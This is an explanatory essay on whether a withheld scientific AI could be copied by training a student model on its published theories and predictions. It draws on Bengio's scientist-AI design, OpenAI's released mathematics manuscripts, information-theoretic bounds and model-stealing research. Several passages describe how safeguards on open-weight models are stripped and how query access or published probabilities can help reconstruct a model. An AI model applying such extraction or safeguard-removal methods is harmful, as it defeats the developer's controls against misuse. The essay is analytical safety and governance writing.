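# Training a copy of a withheld scientific AI from its published theories

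## What a scientist AI would publish, and what it means to copy it

A laboratory that builds a powerful AI system for science can publish the system's findings and withhold its weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a neural network learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the system. Published papers and tables of predictions don't contain the weights, but they are text, and developers train language models on text. Another group could therefore train its own model on everything the laboratory has published. If that model came close to the original, withholding the weights would have achieved little.

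A withheld model is one whose developer publishes its outputs but keeps the weights closed and lets no outsider query it. The published corpus is all the theories, explanations, proofs and predictions from the model that have been made public. How much a copier could recover from this corpus matters most for a scientist AI, which would produce little else.

### The design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. A scientist AI has no goals. It explains data with theories and answers questions with probabilities. It is meant to speed up research, check AI agents' actions before the agents carry them out, and help people build even more capable AI safely.

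The world model, one of the design's two parts, takes in observations and generates theories that could explain them, written as statements about what causes what, in ordinary or formal language. It gives each theory a weight rather than choosing one. The weight is proportional to how probable the observations would be if the theory were true, multiplied by a factor for the theory's simplicity. That factor halves with every additional bit needed to write the theory down, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

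The inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. To get it, the machine averages over the theories. Bengio and colleagues describe the rule in words; in symbols it is

P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The bar means "given". The left side is the probability of the answer, given the question and everything observed so far. P(answer | question, theory) is the probability of the answer if one particular theory is correct. P(theory | data) is the weight of that theory given the observations, and the weights of all the theories add up to one.

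In an invented example, a catalyst in a chemical plant is losing activity, and the world model has generated three theories: carbon deposits cover the surface (weight 0.6), the metal particles have clumped together (0.3), or an impurity has poisoned the metal (0.1). An engineer asks whether burning the surface clean in hot air will restore the catalyst. The probability of success is 0.9 if the cause is carbon, 0.2 if it is clumping, and 0.1 if it is poisoning. The inference machine should return 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.61. A system that relied only on the leading theory would return 0.9, and avoiding that overconfidence is a large part of the reason for averaging.

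Nobody can list all the theories for a real problem, so the inference machine would be a neural network that learns to give the averaged answer directly (amortized inference). Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the methods for generating weighted theories only in narrow domains, and only on theories short enough for networks much smaller than those in leading AI systems to handle.

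### What LawZero has added

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is LawZero's most formal account of the design. The design represents the world as a vast set of statements, each true or false. One network, the Predictor, is trained to estimate the probability that a statement is true in a given context. A second network, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on the question, like the steps in a proof sketch. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and averages over several sets of them. The system can then return the statements with its estimated probability, as an explanation.

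Most of the training text also becomes a record that a certain source made a certain claim, and the Predictor separately estimates whether the claim is true. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while a system that records who claimed what would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

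In the 2025 proposal, the world model produces theories as explicit objects. In the later overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, much of the causal picture is implicit in the network that estimates probabilities, and a generator extracts the parts needed to answer a question. A published theory would then contain only part of what the weights contain. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that the Predictor could also have internal representations that are never expressed as statements, and publishing its theories would not reveal these.

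No full scientist AI exists. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that labels the training data but gives no finished algorithm, and its claims about accuracy rest on assumptions that still need testing. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate "core components" of the system. In September the Canadian and German governments provided LawZero with C$300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will go towards a larger research team and computing infrastructure. Evidence about copying therefore has to come from existing systems, namely language models, protein and materials models, and an unreleased OpenAI model that produced mathematics the company has published.

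### Publishing the results and keeping the weights

A laboratory with a working scientist AI could publish the leading theories in a field, with or without the weight assigned to each. It could publish explanations at several depths, since Bengio and colleagues intended in 2025 for users to be able to ask why each step of an argument holds, and then ask the same about the reasons given. It could publish predictions in long tables of statements, each with a probability. The design also includes a component that suggests informative experiments, and those suggestions would be useful to any experimental laboratory. Researchers could use all of this without running the model.

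The laboratory chooses the questions behind everything it releases. Readers cannot ask follow-up questions, and they may never see theories with a small weight or answers that the laboratory judged too risky.

The main reason to withhold the model is that anyone with its weights could run it without its safeguards. In the 2026 design, a separate layer of code, the guardrail, checks each answer before release. If giving the answer would raise the estimated odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold, the system returns no prediction. The Predictor itself produces a number for every query, so without the guardrail it would give those answers too. Bengio and colleagues' proof would not help, because it concerns the chance that training yields a Predictor that is itself dangerous, and they exclude deliberate misuse by people from its scope.

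The 2025 paper's examples of such misuse include designing biological weapons and tailoring propaganda to particular voters. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what someone with a given goal would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that access must be "restricted and regulated", but they expect that a public interface could be made safe if it accepted only factual questions and refused questions about how agents would behave. Withholding the model is stricter, since outsiders cannot ask it anything.

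Experience with language models suggests that the worry about safeguards is realistic. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes her team's tests of several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The team found that their capabilities were comparable to those of the most advanced models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Guerra adds that users can find ways around the safeguards of closed models too, and that information from a model is one small step towards a biological attack, since the attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. Withholding weights therefore blocks one of several routes to misuse. It also hinders research by people who cannot or will not depend on a company's servers.

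A model trained on the published corpus would arrive without the original's guardrail. Its owner would decide whether to add one.

### Distillation

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student takes on some of the teacher's abilities. The student's builder does not need the teacher's weights or any knowledge of how the teacher works inside. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues cited Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's 2015 account of distillation and proposed a benign use, in which a laboratory might distil a general scientist AI into narrow models that each know only one branch of science. That laboratory would own the teacher and could ask it anything, whereas a copier working from publications has much less to train on.

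The student usually starts from a base model, a network that has already learned language and much general knowledge from a very large body of text. The copier then continues training it on a chosen set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. The student's resulting abilities come partly from the base model and partly from the teacher, and experiments on distillation have to separate the two.

During fine-tuning on text, the student assigns a probability at each position to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts its weights to make the word that actually follows more probable. If q(w) is the student's probability for the word w, training reduces the penalty −log q(w) for the word that appears in the text.

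A teacher's probabilities carry more information than its text. Suppose that after the words "the deposit consists mainly of" the teacher gives "carbon" 0.70, "sulphur" 0.25 and "iron" 0.05. The printed sentence shows only "carbon", and a student that trains on it learns to favour that word. With the whole list p(w), the copier can use the penalty −Σ p(w) log q(w), where q(w) is the student's probability for each word. The penalty is smallest when q equals p, so the student also learns that sulphur was a serious alternative and iron an unlikely one. Many samples of the same sentence would reveal the same proportions, since "sulphur" would appear in about a quarter of them, but publications rarely print a passage more than once, so outsiders who train on published prose have only the words the teacher chose.

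Published predictions are an exception, and a scientist AI would publish many, because its basic output is the probability that a statement is true. If the laboratory publishes "burning off will restore this catalyst: 0.61", a copier has the teacher's complete answer to that question and can train the student to return 0.61. For the questions it covers, a table of such predictions is better training material than a table of "yes" or "no" verdicts. But it covers only the questions the laboratory chose. To choose new ones, the copier would need query access, the ability to put its own questions to the teacher, which a published corpus does not provide.

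### Three targets for a copier

"Copying the model" can mean at least three things, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

1. The student knows the published results and can apply them. It can state a theory, reproduce a proof and work out a consequence that the text leaves to the reader.
2. The student gives the same answers as the withheld model on questions like the published ones, such as the same kind of prediction for a catalyst that is missing from the tables.
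3. The student matches the withheld model everywhere, including in fields where the laboratory has published nothing and in finding new theories.

An ordinary exam can test whether the copy knows the published results. To test whether it agrees with the original on similar questions, the copier can set aside some of the published predictions, train on the rest, and compare the copy's answers with the ones set aside. Outsiders can't test whether the two agree on every question, because the laboratory has withheld the answers they would need.

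In the catalyst example, a student can succeed at the first target and remain far from the third. Suppose the laboratory publishes the carbon theory, the evidence for it and several hundred predictions about burning off the deposits. A student that learned all of this thoroughly could explain how the deposits form and advise a plant on when to burn them off. After training on the published probabilities, it might also give a probability near 0.61 for a similar catalyst.

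Now the plant tries the treatment and it fails. The probability of failure was 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 under the three theories. The withheld model multiplies each theory's old weight by its probability of failure and rescales, so the weights move from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.15, 0.62 and 0.23. Clumping is now the leading explanation. The student has learned only one theory from the corpus, so it has no alternative to switch to unless its base model supplies one. The base model may supply clumping, which is in chemistry textbooks, but it could not supply a theory that only the withheld model had found.

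The laboratory could close this gap by publishing all three theories with their weights, so that anyone could do the update by hand. But if the laboratory had never published on batteries, this would not help a student model with a question about a failing battery. The withheld model would generate theories for the new case, and the student would have to do the same with whatever ability its base model and its training on catalysts had given it.

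Fidelity is how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's, right or wrong. Capability is how well a model solves tasks, whether or not its answers match the teacher's. The second and third targets are defined by fidelity, but a laboratory that withholds a model for safety has more reason to fear capability. A student whose answers differ from the withheld model's on half of chemistry could still answer a dangerous question correctly. If that question is close to published work, a student that has reached only the second target may be enough. If it is in a field that the laboratory has chosen not to publish on, the copier needs a student whose ability extends well beyond the corpus, or a base model that was already close to being able to answer it.

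## What a published corpus contains: OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

The closest existing case of a published corpus from a withheld model is in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by a model it had neither released nor named. OpenAI gave the model problems and it returned proofs, without the rival theories and probabilities that a scientist AI would give. But like the copier described above, outsiders can read what the model wrote and cannot question it.

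### The August and October releases

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller release, came first, on 1 August. It announced results on ten long-standing problems in fields such as sphere packing, coding theory and quantum complexity. An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, produced the results, and people used the same model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. The model then wrote a proof of each result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and OpenAI added the model's own narration of its thinking. The manuscripts fill 249 pages, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026). OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, but as the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out, it did not say how many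 other problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

The October release was far larger but less complete for each result. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, grouped into 372 families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can hold a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems during an evaluation. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

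About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Only ten families come with an account of the model's reasoning, and all ten accounts are abridged summaries. Reports conflict on whether OpenAI released any of the prompts, the instructions it gave the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it released none, although an advisory group of mathematicians had asked for them, while Leech and colleagues count ten proofs that have them. Either way, more than 350 families have no published prompt. The manuscripts carry an open-source licence, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Such licences generally let others copy and adapt the material, so anyone trying to copy the model would probably not need OpenAI's permission to train on the manuscripts.

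OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, thought seven of them relevant and found only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

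OpenAI announced further results on 26 October. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that it added two manuscripts to the repository, one on the behaviour of waves and one on the limits of fast algorithms. OpenAI withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the committee releases it, a copier has only the claim that a proof exists.

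The model that produced the manuscripts was still not public on 29 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra twelve days earlier, as reported in International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Neither Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) nor Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) mentions anyone training a model on the repository. Without a reported experiment, the corpus's value to someone copying the model has to be judged from its contents.

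### The repository as training material

A trainer needs examples that pair an input with a good output, and the repository supplies several kinds. A theorem's statement can serve as the question and the manuscript as the answer, so the trainer doesn't need the missing prompts. Where a Lean proof exists, the trainer can pair it with the same statement, and a computer can confirm that the proof is valid. Some families contain alternative proofs, so the student occasionally sees more than one of the teacher's answers to the same question.

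The manuscripts and the Lean files may not match, so it is risky to treat them as translations of each other. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, together with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution, and that OpenAI accepts its models may have found two proofs. When Leech and colleagues wrote in October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the larger release match the original problems.

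The repository contains only a small fraction of the text that the model produced, by a rough calculation. The ten August results filled 249 pages, or about 25 pages each. If the October manuscripts are as long, and a page holds 1,000 tokens (the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes), then each has about 25,000 tokens and all 722 have about 18 million. OpenAI says that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between 1 million and 20 million tokens. If the model used as many on each of the 4,000 problems, it produced between 4 billion and 80 billion tokens. The repository would then hold one token for every 220 to 4,400 that the model produced.

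The missing tokens include the special cases the model tried first, the lemmas it discarded and the points at which it changed its approach. They also include everything it wrote about the other 3,600 or so problems. The model may have solved some of those, since OpenAI published only what it considered significant enough, but the company has said that thousands went unsolved. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the list of unsolved problems as well.

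The corpus may also omit how the questions arose. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they suspected the model had posed them itself, rather than anyone at OpenAI. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model is skilled at choosing problems, and the repository contains the problems it chose but not the ones it considered and dropped.

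### How selection affects a student

Publishing only successes distorts what a student model can learn about methods. Suppose the withheld model tries method A on 1,000 problems and succeeds on 50, then tries method B on 50 similar problems and succeeds on 40. The corpus would contain 50 proofs by A and 40 by B. A student that imitates it would start with A slightly more often, although B works 80% of the time and A only 5%. The number of published proofs depends on how often the model tried a method and how often it worked, and a trainer could separate the two only with a record of the failures.

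The student also gets no examples of giving up. OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems it posed, yet every manuscript in the corpus ends with a result. A student trained on nothing else would learn to answer mathematical questions with finished proofs. Given a false statement, it would tend to produce something that looks like a proof of it. The base model's earlier training may counteract this, because it included plenty of text in which people fail or change their minds.

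For a scientist AI, the damage would depend on what the laboratory published. A full table of predictions would include low probabilities, so a student could learn when the teacher assigns a low probability to a statement. A collection of only the theories that held up would resemble OpenAI's repository. In the catalyst example, it would include the carbon theory but omit the poisoning theory, which the model had given a weight of 0.1.

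OpenAI has also discarded most of the failed proofs, so the trainer has less sorting to do than someone with unlimited access to the model's raw output, who would have to separate correct proofs from incorrect ones. A student trained on the remaining proofs could be right more often than one trained on everything. It would be a less faithful copy, because it would no longer reproduce the teacher's mistakes, but it might be more capable.

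The sorting is incomplete, because more than half of the main results lack a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to turn out correct or repairable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A cautious trainer could keep only the formalised results, but would lose over half of the corpus. The mistakes already found are also useful, because OpenAI's policy is to issue corrections as new versions and leave the old ones public. A trainer can therefore set a faulty argument beside its repair, or beside the note that explains why OpenAI withdrew it. These examples are the closest thing in the repository to a record of failure, but the three withdrawn and fourteen revised manuscripts supply at most seventeen of them, and probably fewer, since the revisions also included clearer hypotheses and a corrected citation.

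### Counting the bits

Any text can reveal only a limited amount about its author, and that limit is easy to estimate for this corpus. The estimate uses the penalty that fine-tuning reduces, −log q, where q is the probability the student assigns to the token that actually follows. With base-2 logarithms, this penalty is the student's surprisal in bits. It is 1 bit when q is 1/2, 2 bits when q is 1/4, and zero when q is 1.

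Adding up the surprise over the whole corpus gives an upper bound on what the student can learn about the teacher:

information about the teacher ≤ entropy of the text ≤ student's expected total surprise

Entropy is the average surprise of a reader whose probabilities are exactly right. The first inequality holds because a text cannot carry more information about one thing than it carries in total. The second holds because a student with less accurate probabilities is more surprised on average than that reader.

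For OpenAI's manuscripts, suppose that a strong base model has an average surprise of 2 bits per token. Nobody has published a measurement for this text, and the true figure could easily be half or twice that. With the 25,000 tokens per manuscript assumed above, the total is

722 manuscripts × 25,000 tokens × 2 bits ≈ 36 million bits

That is about 4.5 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photo. Much of it has nothing to do with mathematical ability, because the student also cannot fully predict the notation, the order of the sections or the wording of the introduction.

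A large model can store far more. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that language models can hold about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights), and in 2025 Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits. OpenAI has not said how large its model is, but if the model has a trillion parameters, it could hold 2 trillion to 3.6 trillion bits by these estimates, or 55,000 to 100,000 times the ceiling for the manuscripts.

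The estimate leaves out the Lean files, and the October manuscripts may be longer than the August ones. But even if the true total were a hundred times larger, the corpus would amount to less than 0.2% of the model's capacity, so even a perfect training method could not reconstruct the weights of such a model from its papers.

### What the count leaves out

The student starts as a base model trained on much of the same public text as the teacher, and both can already use English, programming and the standard theorems of algebra. The copier therefore has to supply only what the teacher has and the student lacks, and does not need to reconstruct the weights. The comparison with 2 trillion bits would apply to a student that started with nothing.

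Whether the manuscripts could hold that part depends first on its size. If the student already had 99.99% of the teacher's 2 trillion bits, 200 million would be missing, five or six times the ceiling for the manuscripts. At 99.999%, 20 million would be missing, which is below the ceiling. No one outside OpenAI knows which figure is closer, or whether a percentage describes the difference well. Even if the missing part were below the ceiling, the manuscripts would still have to contain the particular bits that the student lacks. If the teacher's main advantage is its skill in searching for proofs, 18 million tokens of finished proofs may show little of that skill.

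The count also gives every bit equal value, but in mathematics some bits are more valuable than others. For example, 8,051 is 83 × 97. In information theory, someone who knows the number already has the factors, because the number determines them. Finding them still takes work, and for a number with many hundreds of digits the work is beyond any existing computer. Similarly, a reader with unlimited time could find a proof by going through every possible argument in order of length, so the proof adds almost no information to the statement of the theorem. But publishing it may save a reader with limited time years of effort.

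Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information for learners whose computing power is limited. They consider all the programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that makes this sum smallest:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average surprise that remains when the program predicts the data. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure a learner with that much computing power can extract. They call the second the time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random to that learner.

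Two of their examples show how this differs from the older measures. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program that turns a short secret key into a long string of digits. To a reader without the key and with limited time, the string is almost pure noise, so its entropy is close to the maximum and its epiplexity is close to zero. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. A learner that doesn't have enough compute to simulate every cell does better by learning which shapes emerge and how they move and collide. It ends up with a longer program than the one that generated the data, because it has learned patterns that computation created and that were not visible in the rules.

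Proofs belong with the second example. Finzi and colleagues mention mathematicians, who gain new knowledge by reasoning from axioms without outside information. OpenAI's model did hours of such work for each result, and a student can read the outcome with a tiny fraction of the computation. Suppose that a proof depends on choosing the right construction out of a million candidates. Naming it takes 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and those 20 bits can save a million trials. By the same reasoning, 36 million bits of manuscripts could save an enormous amount of computing for someone working on the same or closely related problems.

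Epiplexity does not raise the limit on what the text contains, though. The definition also applies to a learner that already has a base model, and one program available to that learner is the base model unchanged. The sum for that program is about 36 million bits, almost all of it surprise. The best program's sum can be no larger, so the learner can extract at most about 36 million bits of structure from the manuscripts. The amount is probably far smaller, since Finzi and colleagues find that a typical dataset contains orders of magnitude less structure than random content. To get more than this out of the corpus, a copier would have to do further computation with it, for instance by using the published theorems to solve new problems and training on the solutions.

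Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure will help with a given task. A student could learn all 372 families of results and still be unable to prove a new theorem.

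## Learning from a fixed corpus compared with asking questions

Learning theory provides ways to estimate how much a student model has to read before it agrees with its teacher. The estimate depends on the number of examples, what each contains and who chose them. People who copy commercial models can choose their own questions, sometimes sending them through hundreds of accounts, but a reader of a published corpus can't.

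### The number of published answers

The simplest result concerns a copier with a finite list of candidate models, one of which matches the teacher exactly. The copier reads n published questions with their answers and picks any candidate that agrees with all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, this candidate will disagree with the teacher on at most a fraction ε of new questions, provided that

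n ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here H is the set of candidates, |H| is the number of candidates, and ln is the natural logarithm. The copier chooses ε, the rate of disagreement it will tolerate, and δ, the risk it accepts that the corpus happens to be misleading.

The proof starts with a candidate that disagrees with the teacher on more than a fraction ε of all questions. This candidate matches the teacher on one random question with probability below 1 − ε, and on n independent ones with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the probability that any of them fits the whole corpus is at most |H|e^(−εn). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for n gives the bound.

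Suppose 10,000 bits are enough to describe how fine-tuning changes a base model, which allows 2^10,000 possible changes. Then ln|H| is about 6,931. For 1% disagreement and a 1% risk, the copier needs 100 × (6,931 + 4.6), or about 694,000 answers. If the description takes a million bits, the number rises to about 69 million. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and neural networks often learn from far fewer examples than such bounds require. A better base model helps because it leaves fewer plausible candidates.

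The proof multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the questions are independent, but published results tend to come in clusters. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, analysed an extreme case in which K accounts each collect the same T outputs from a model. The copier then has KT items, but the gap between its errors on new cases and its errors on the training data shrinks at a rate of 1/√T, as if it had only T items. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts form 372 families. If the manuscripts in each family were exact repeats, this gap would be about 1.4 times as wide as with 722 independent results. They are not exact repeats, so the actual increase is smaller.

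The bound also covers only new questions that come from the same source and in the same proportions as the published ones. If 95% of the published questions are about platinum catalysts, a student that is wrong on 1% of questions overall could be wrong on 20% of those about other metals.

### Choosing the questions

Suppose burning a catalyst clean is safe up to some temperature between 0 and 1,000 °C and ruins the metal above it. The copier needs to find this limit to within one degree. With query access, it can ask whether 500 °C is safe, then ask about 750 °C if it is or 250 °C if it isn't. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions narrow it to just under one degree.

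A copier with a list of random temperatures, each marked "safe" or "unsafe", can tell only that the limit lies between the hottest safe temperature and the coolest unsafe one. With n examples, this gap averages about 2,000/n degrees. The copier needs about 2,000 examples for an average gap of one degree, and about 6,600 to be 99% sure that the gap is at most one degree. For 1,000 candidate limits, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the general bound is about 11,500 examples. It is higher because it does not use the ordering of the candidates.

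*Activized Learning* (2011) states that, for problems of this kind, log₂(m) + 1 chosen questions can replace m random examples, so about 21 questions would replace a million examples. But reductions this large are rare. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls them an ambitious goal and notes that researchers have proved them possible only in certain special cases.

If the laboratory publishes answers only for temperatures below 500 °C and the true limit is 612 °C, every answer in the corpus is "safe". A student that learns to call every temperature safe would pass any test made from held-back parts of the corpus, but would recommend burning at 900 °C. A billion more examples from the same range would show only that the limit is at least 500 °C. A copier with query access could correct the mistake with one question about 900 °C.

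Asking helps less when the right answer is rare. Suppose a reaction works only within a window three degrees wide. The copier can't find the window by halving the range until it knows one temperature at which the reaction works, and finding one by asking at regular steps could take about 330 questions. A published paper that reports success at 612 °C gives the copier that starting point without any questions. The bias towards successes in a corpus like OpenAI's distorts what a student learns about methods, but here it removes most of the search.

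A laboratory that wants to inform its readers chooses its examples deliberately rather than at random. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) points to research on machine teaching, in which a person picks the smallest set of examples that will lead a learner to a particular rule. For the catalyst, two examples are enough, one showing that 612 °C is safe and one showing that 613 °C is not. Scientists often report such boundaries because readers want to know them. The figures for random examples therefore overstate how hard it is to learn the topics that a laboratory explains well.

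### Hard to learn by reading, easy to learn by asking

The bound applies to the number of examples, not to computing time. A corpus can determine the teacher's rule even when the copier has no practical way to find it, just as a very large number has definite factors that may be impractical to compute.

The standard example is a puzzle called parity with noise. Each record contains 100 random bits followed by an answer. The correct answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret set of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. In 10% of the records, the answer is wrong. A few hundred records contain enough information to determine the secret set. But if the set has several members, each position on its own looks unrelated to the answer, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) sets to try. Some methods are faster than trying every set, but researchers widely believe that none is efficient on large puzzles.

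A copier that can ask questions solves the puzzle easily. It submits a string with a 1 in the first position and 0s everywhere else. The correct answer is 1 only if the first position belongs to the secret set. The copier repeats the question 15 times, takes the majority answer to remove the noise, and moves on to the next position. After 1,500 questions, it has the whole set with more than 99% probability. A corpus of random records would almost never include a string with a single 1.

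Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended this contrast to a much larger class of models, hidden Markov models, in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023). A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. Some of these models contain the noisy parity puzzle, so a fast general method for learning them from random sequences would also solve the puzzle. Researchers therefore doubt that such a method exists.

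Kakade and colleagues let the copier choose the opening of a sequence and ask what comes next. If the model returns the exact probability of any continuation, their algorithm can approximate any hidden Markov model in a time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. If the model returns only a random continuation, as a chatbot does, the algorithm is fast only for models with a technical property they call "fidelity", which is unrelated to how closely a student matches its teacher.

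Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, removed that condition. Their result covers any model of low rank. They define rank using a table with a row for every possible opening and a column for every continuation, where each cell contains the probability of that continuation after that opening. The model has rank S if every row is a weighted sum of the same S rows. A hidden Markov model with S states has rank at most S.

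The table is too large to write down, but the copier needs only a few rows. It finds openings whose rows can be combined to produce the others, then works out how the combination changes when another symbol follows. This lets it generate new sequences one symbol at a time. Small errors could compound at each step, so Liu and Moitra's algorithm corrects the estimate as it goes. The number of questions grows polynomially with the rank, the number of symbols, the length of the sequence and the accuracy required.

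The theorem assumes that all sequences have the same length and that the rank is exactly S. Liu and Moitra present this as a simplified setting that mathematicians can analyse, and don't claim that commercial language models satisfy it. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) tried to make the assumptions more realistic in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. They used a table of logarithms of probabilities and required it only to be close to a table of low rank. They then measured how close the table is for OLMo2-1b, a small open language model, using 4,000 openings and continuations of up to 20 tokens.

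The error fell roughly as 1/d^0.1 as the permitted rank d rose, so halving it takes a rank about 1,000 times as large. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem needs a much faster fall. The theorem also assumes that the copier can get the probabilities of all possible next tokens after any text it chooses. Some commercial services have allowed this, but a published corpus does not. The researchers ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a tiny model that writes children's stories, and the copy produced readable but odd sentences. Learning from random samples alone remains hard in the worst case, even when this table has a rank of only two.

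These results prove that asking questions can be far more powerful than learning from a fixed corpus, but they are weak evidence that a scientific corpus is safe to publish. They apply to the models in each class that are hardest to learn, and nobody has shown that a scientific AI would resemble a noisy parity puzzle. Language models routinely learn a great deal from fixed collections of text.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

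Phuong and Lampert studied how much a student gains from seeing the probabilities of a very simple teacher, whose log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a weighted sum of d features of the case. They proved that a student of the same form can recover all the teacher's weights from d random examples with exact probabilities.

Suppose the teacher scores a catalyst on carbon deposits and heat damage. For a catalyst with one unit of carbon and no damage, the laboratory publishes a 0.88 probability that burning will work. The log-odds are about 2, so the weight on carbon is 2. For a catalyst with one unit of carbon and one of damage, it publishes 0.73. The log-odds are about 1, so the weight on damage is −1. The student can then calculate that a catalyst with one unit of carbon and three of damage has log-odds of −1, or a probability of about 0.27, exactly as the teacher would. If the laboratory had published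 only "yes" for the first two catalysts, the student would know only that both log-odds are positive.

The same theorem shows the effect of a gap in the corpus. Suppose the teacher also gives a weight of 3 to palladium content, but no published catalyst contains palladium. A student whose weights all start at zero learns 2, −1 and 0, however many examples it sees, because training never changes the third weight. It will answer questions about palladium catalysts as if the palladium made no difference. A student that starts from a base model would keep the third weight its earlier training gave it.

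Real models are more complex than this. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that results of this type require the teacher and student to represent each case with the same features, but someone copying a withheld neural network doesn't know which features it has learned.

More generally, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* that a student's training objective is less noisy with the true probabilities than with single outcomes, unless the outcomes are certain or don't affect the student's loss. For example, if an event has a probability of 0.61, each observed outcome is either 0 or 1, and estimating the probability with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 95 outcomes. One published probability could therefore replace dozens of published outcomes. In Menon and colleagues' test on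 artificial data, the gain from using probabilities was largest when there were few examples.

They also found that the most accurate teacher does not always produce the most accurate student. They trained image classifiers with 8 to 56 layers and used each to teach an 8-layer student. The deeper teachers classified more images correctly, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became less reliable, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. A scientist AI is meant to give reliable probabilities, so its predictions should make good training material.

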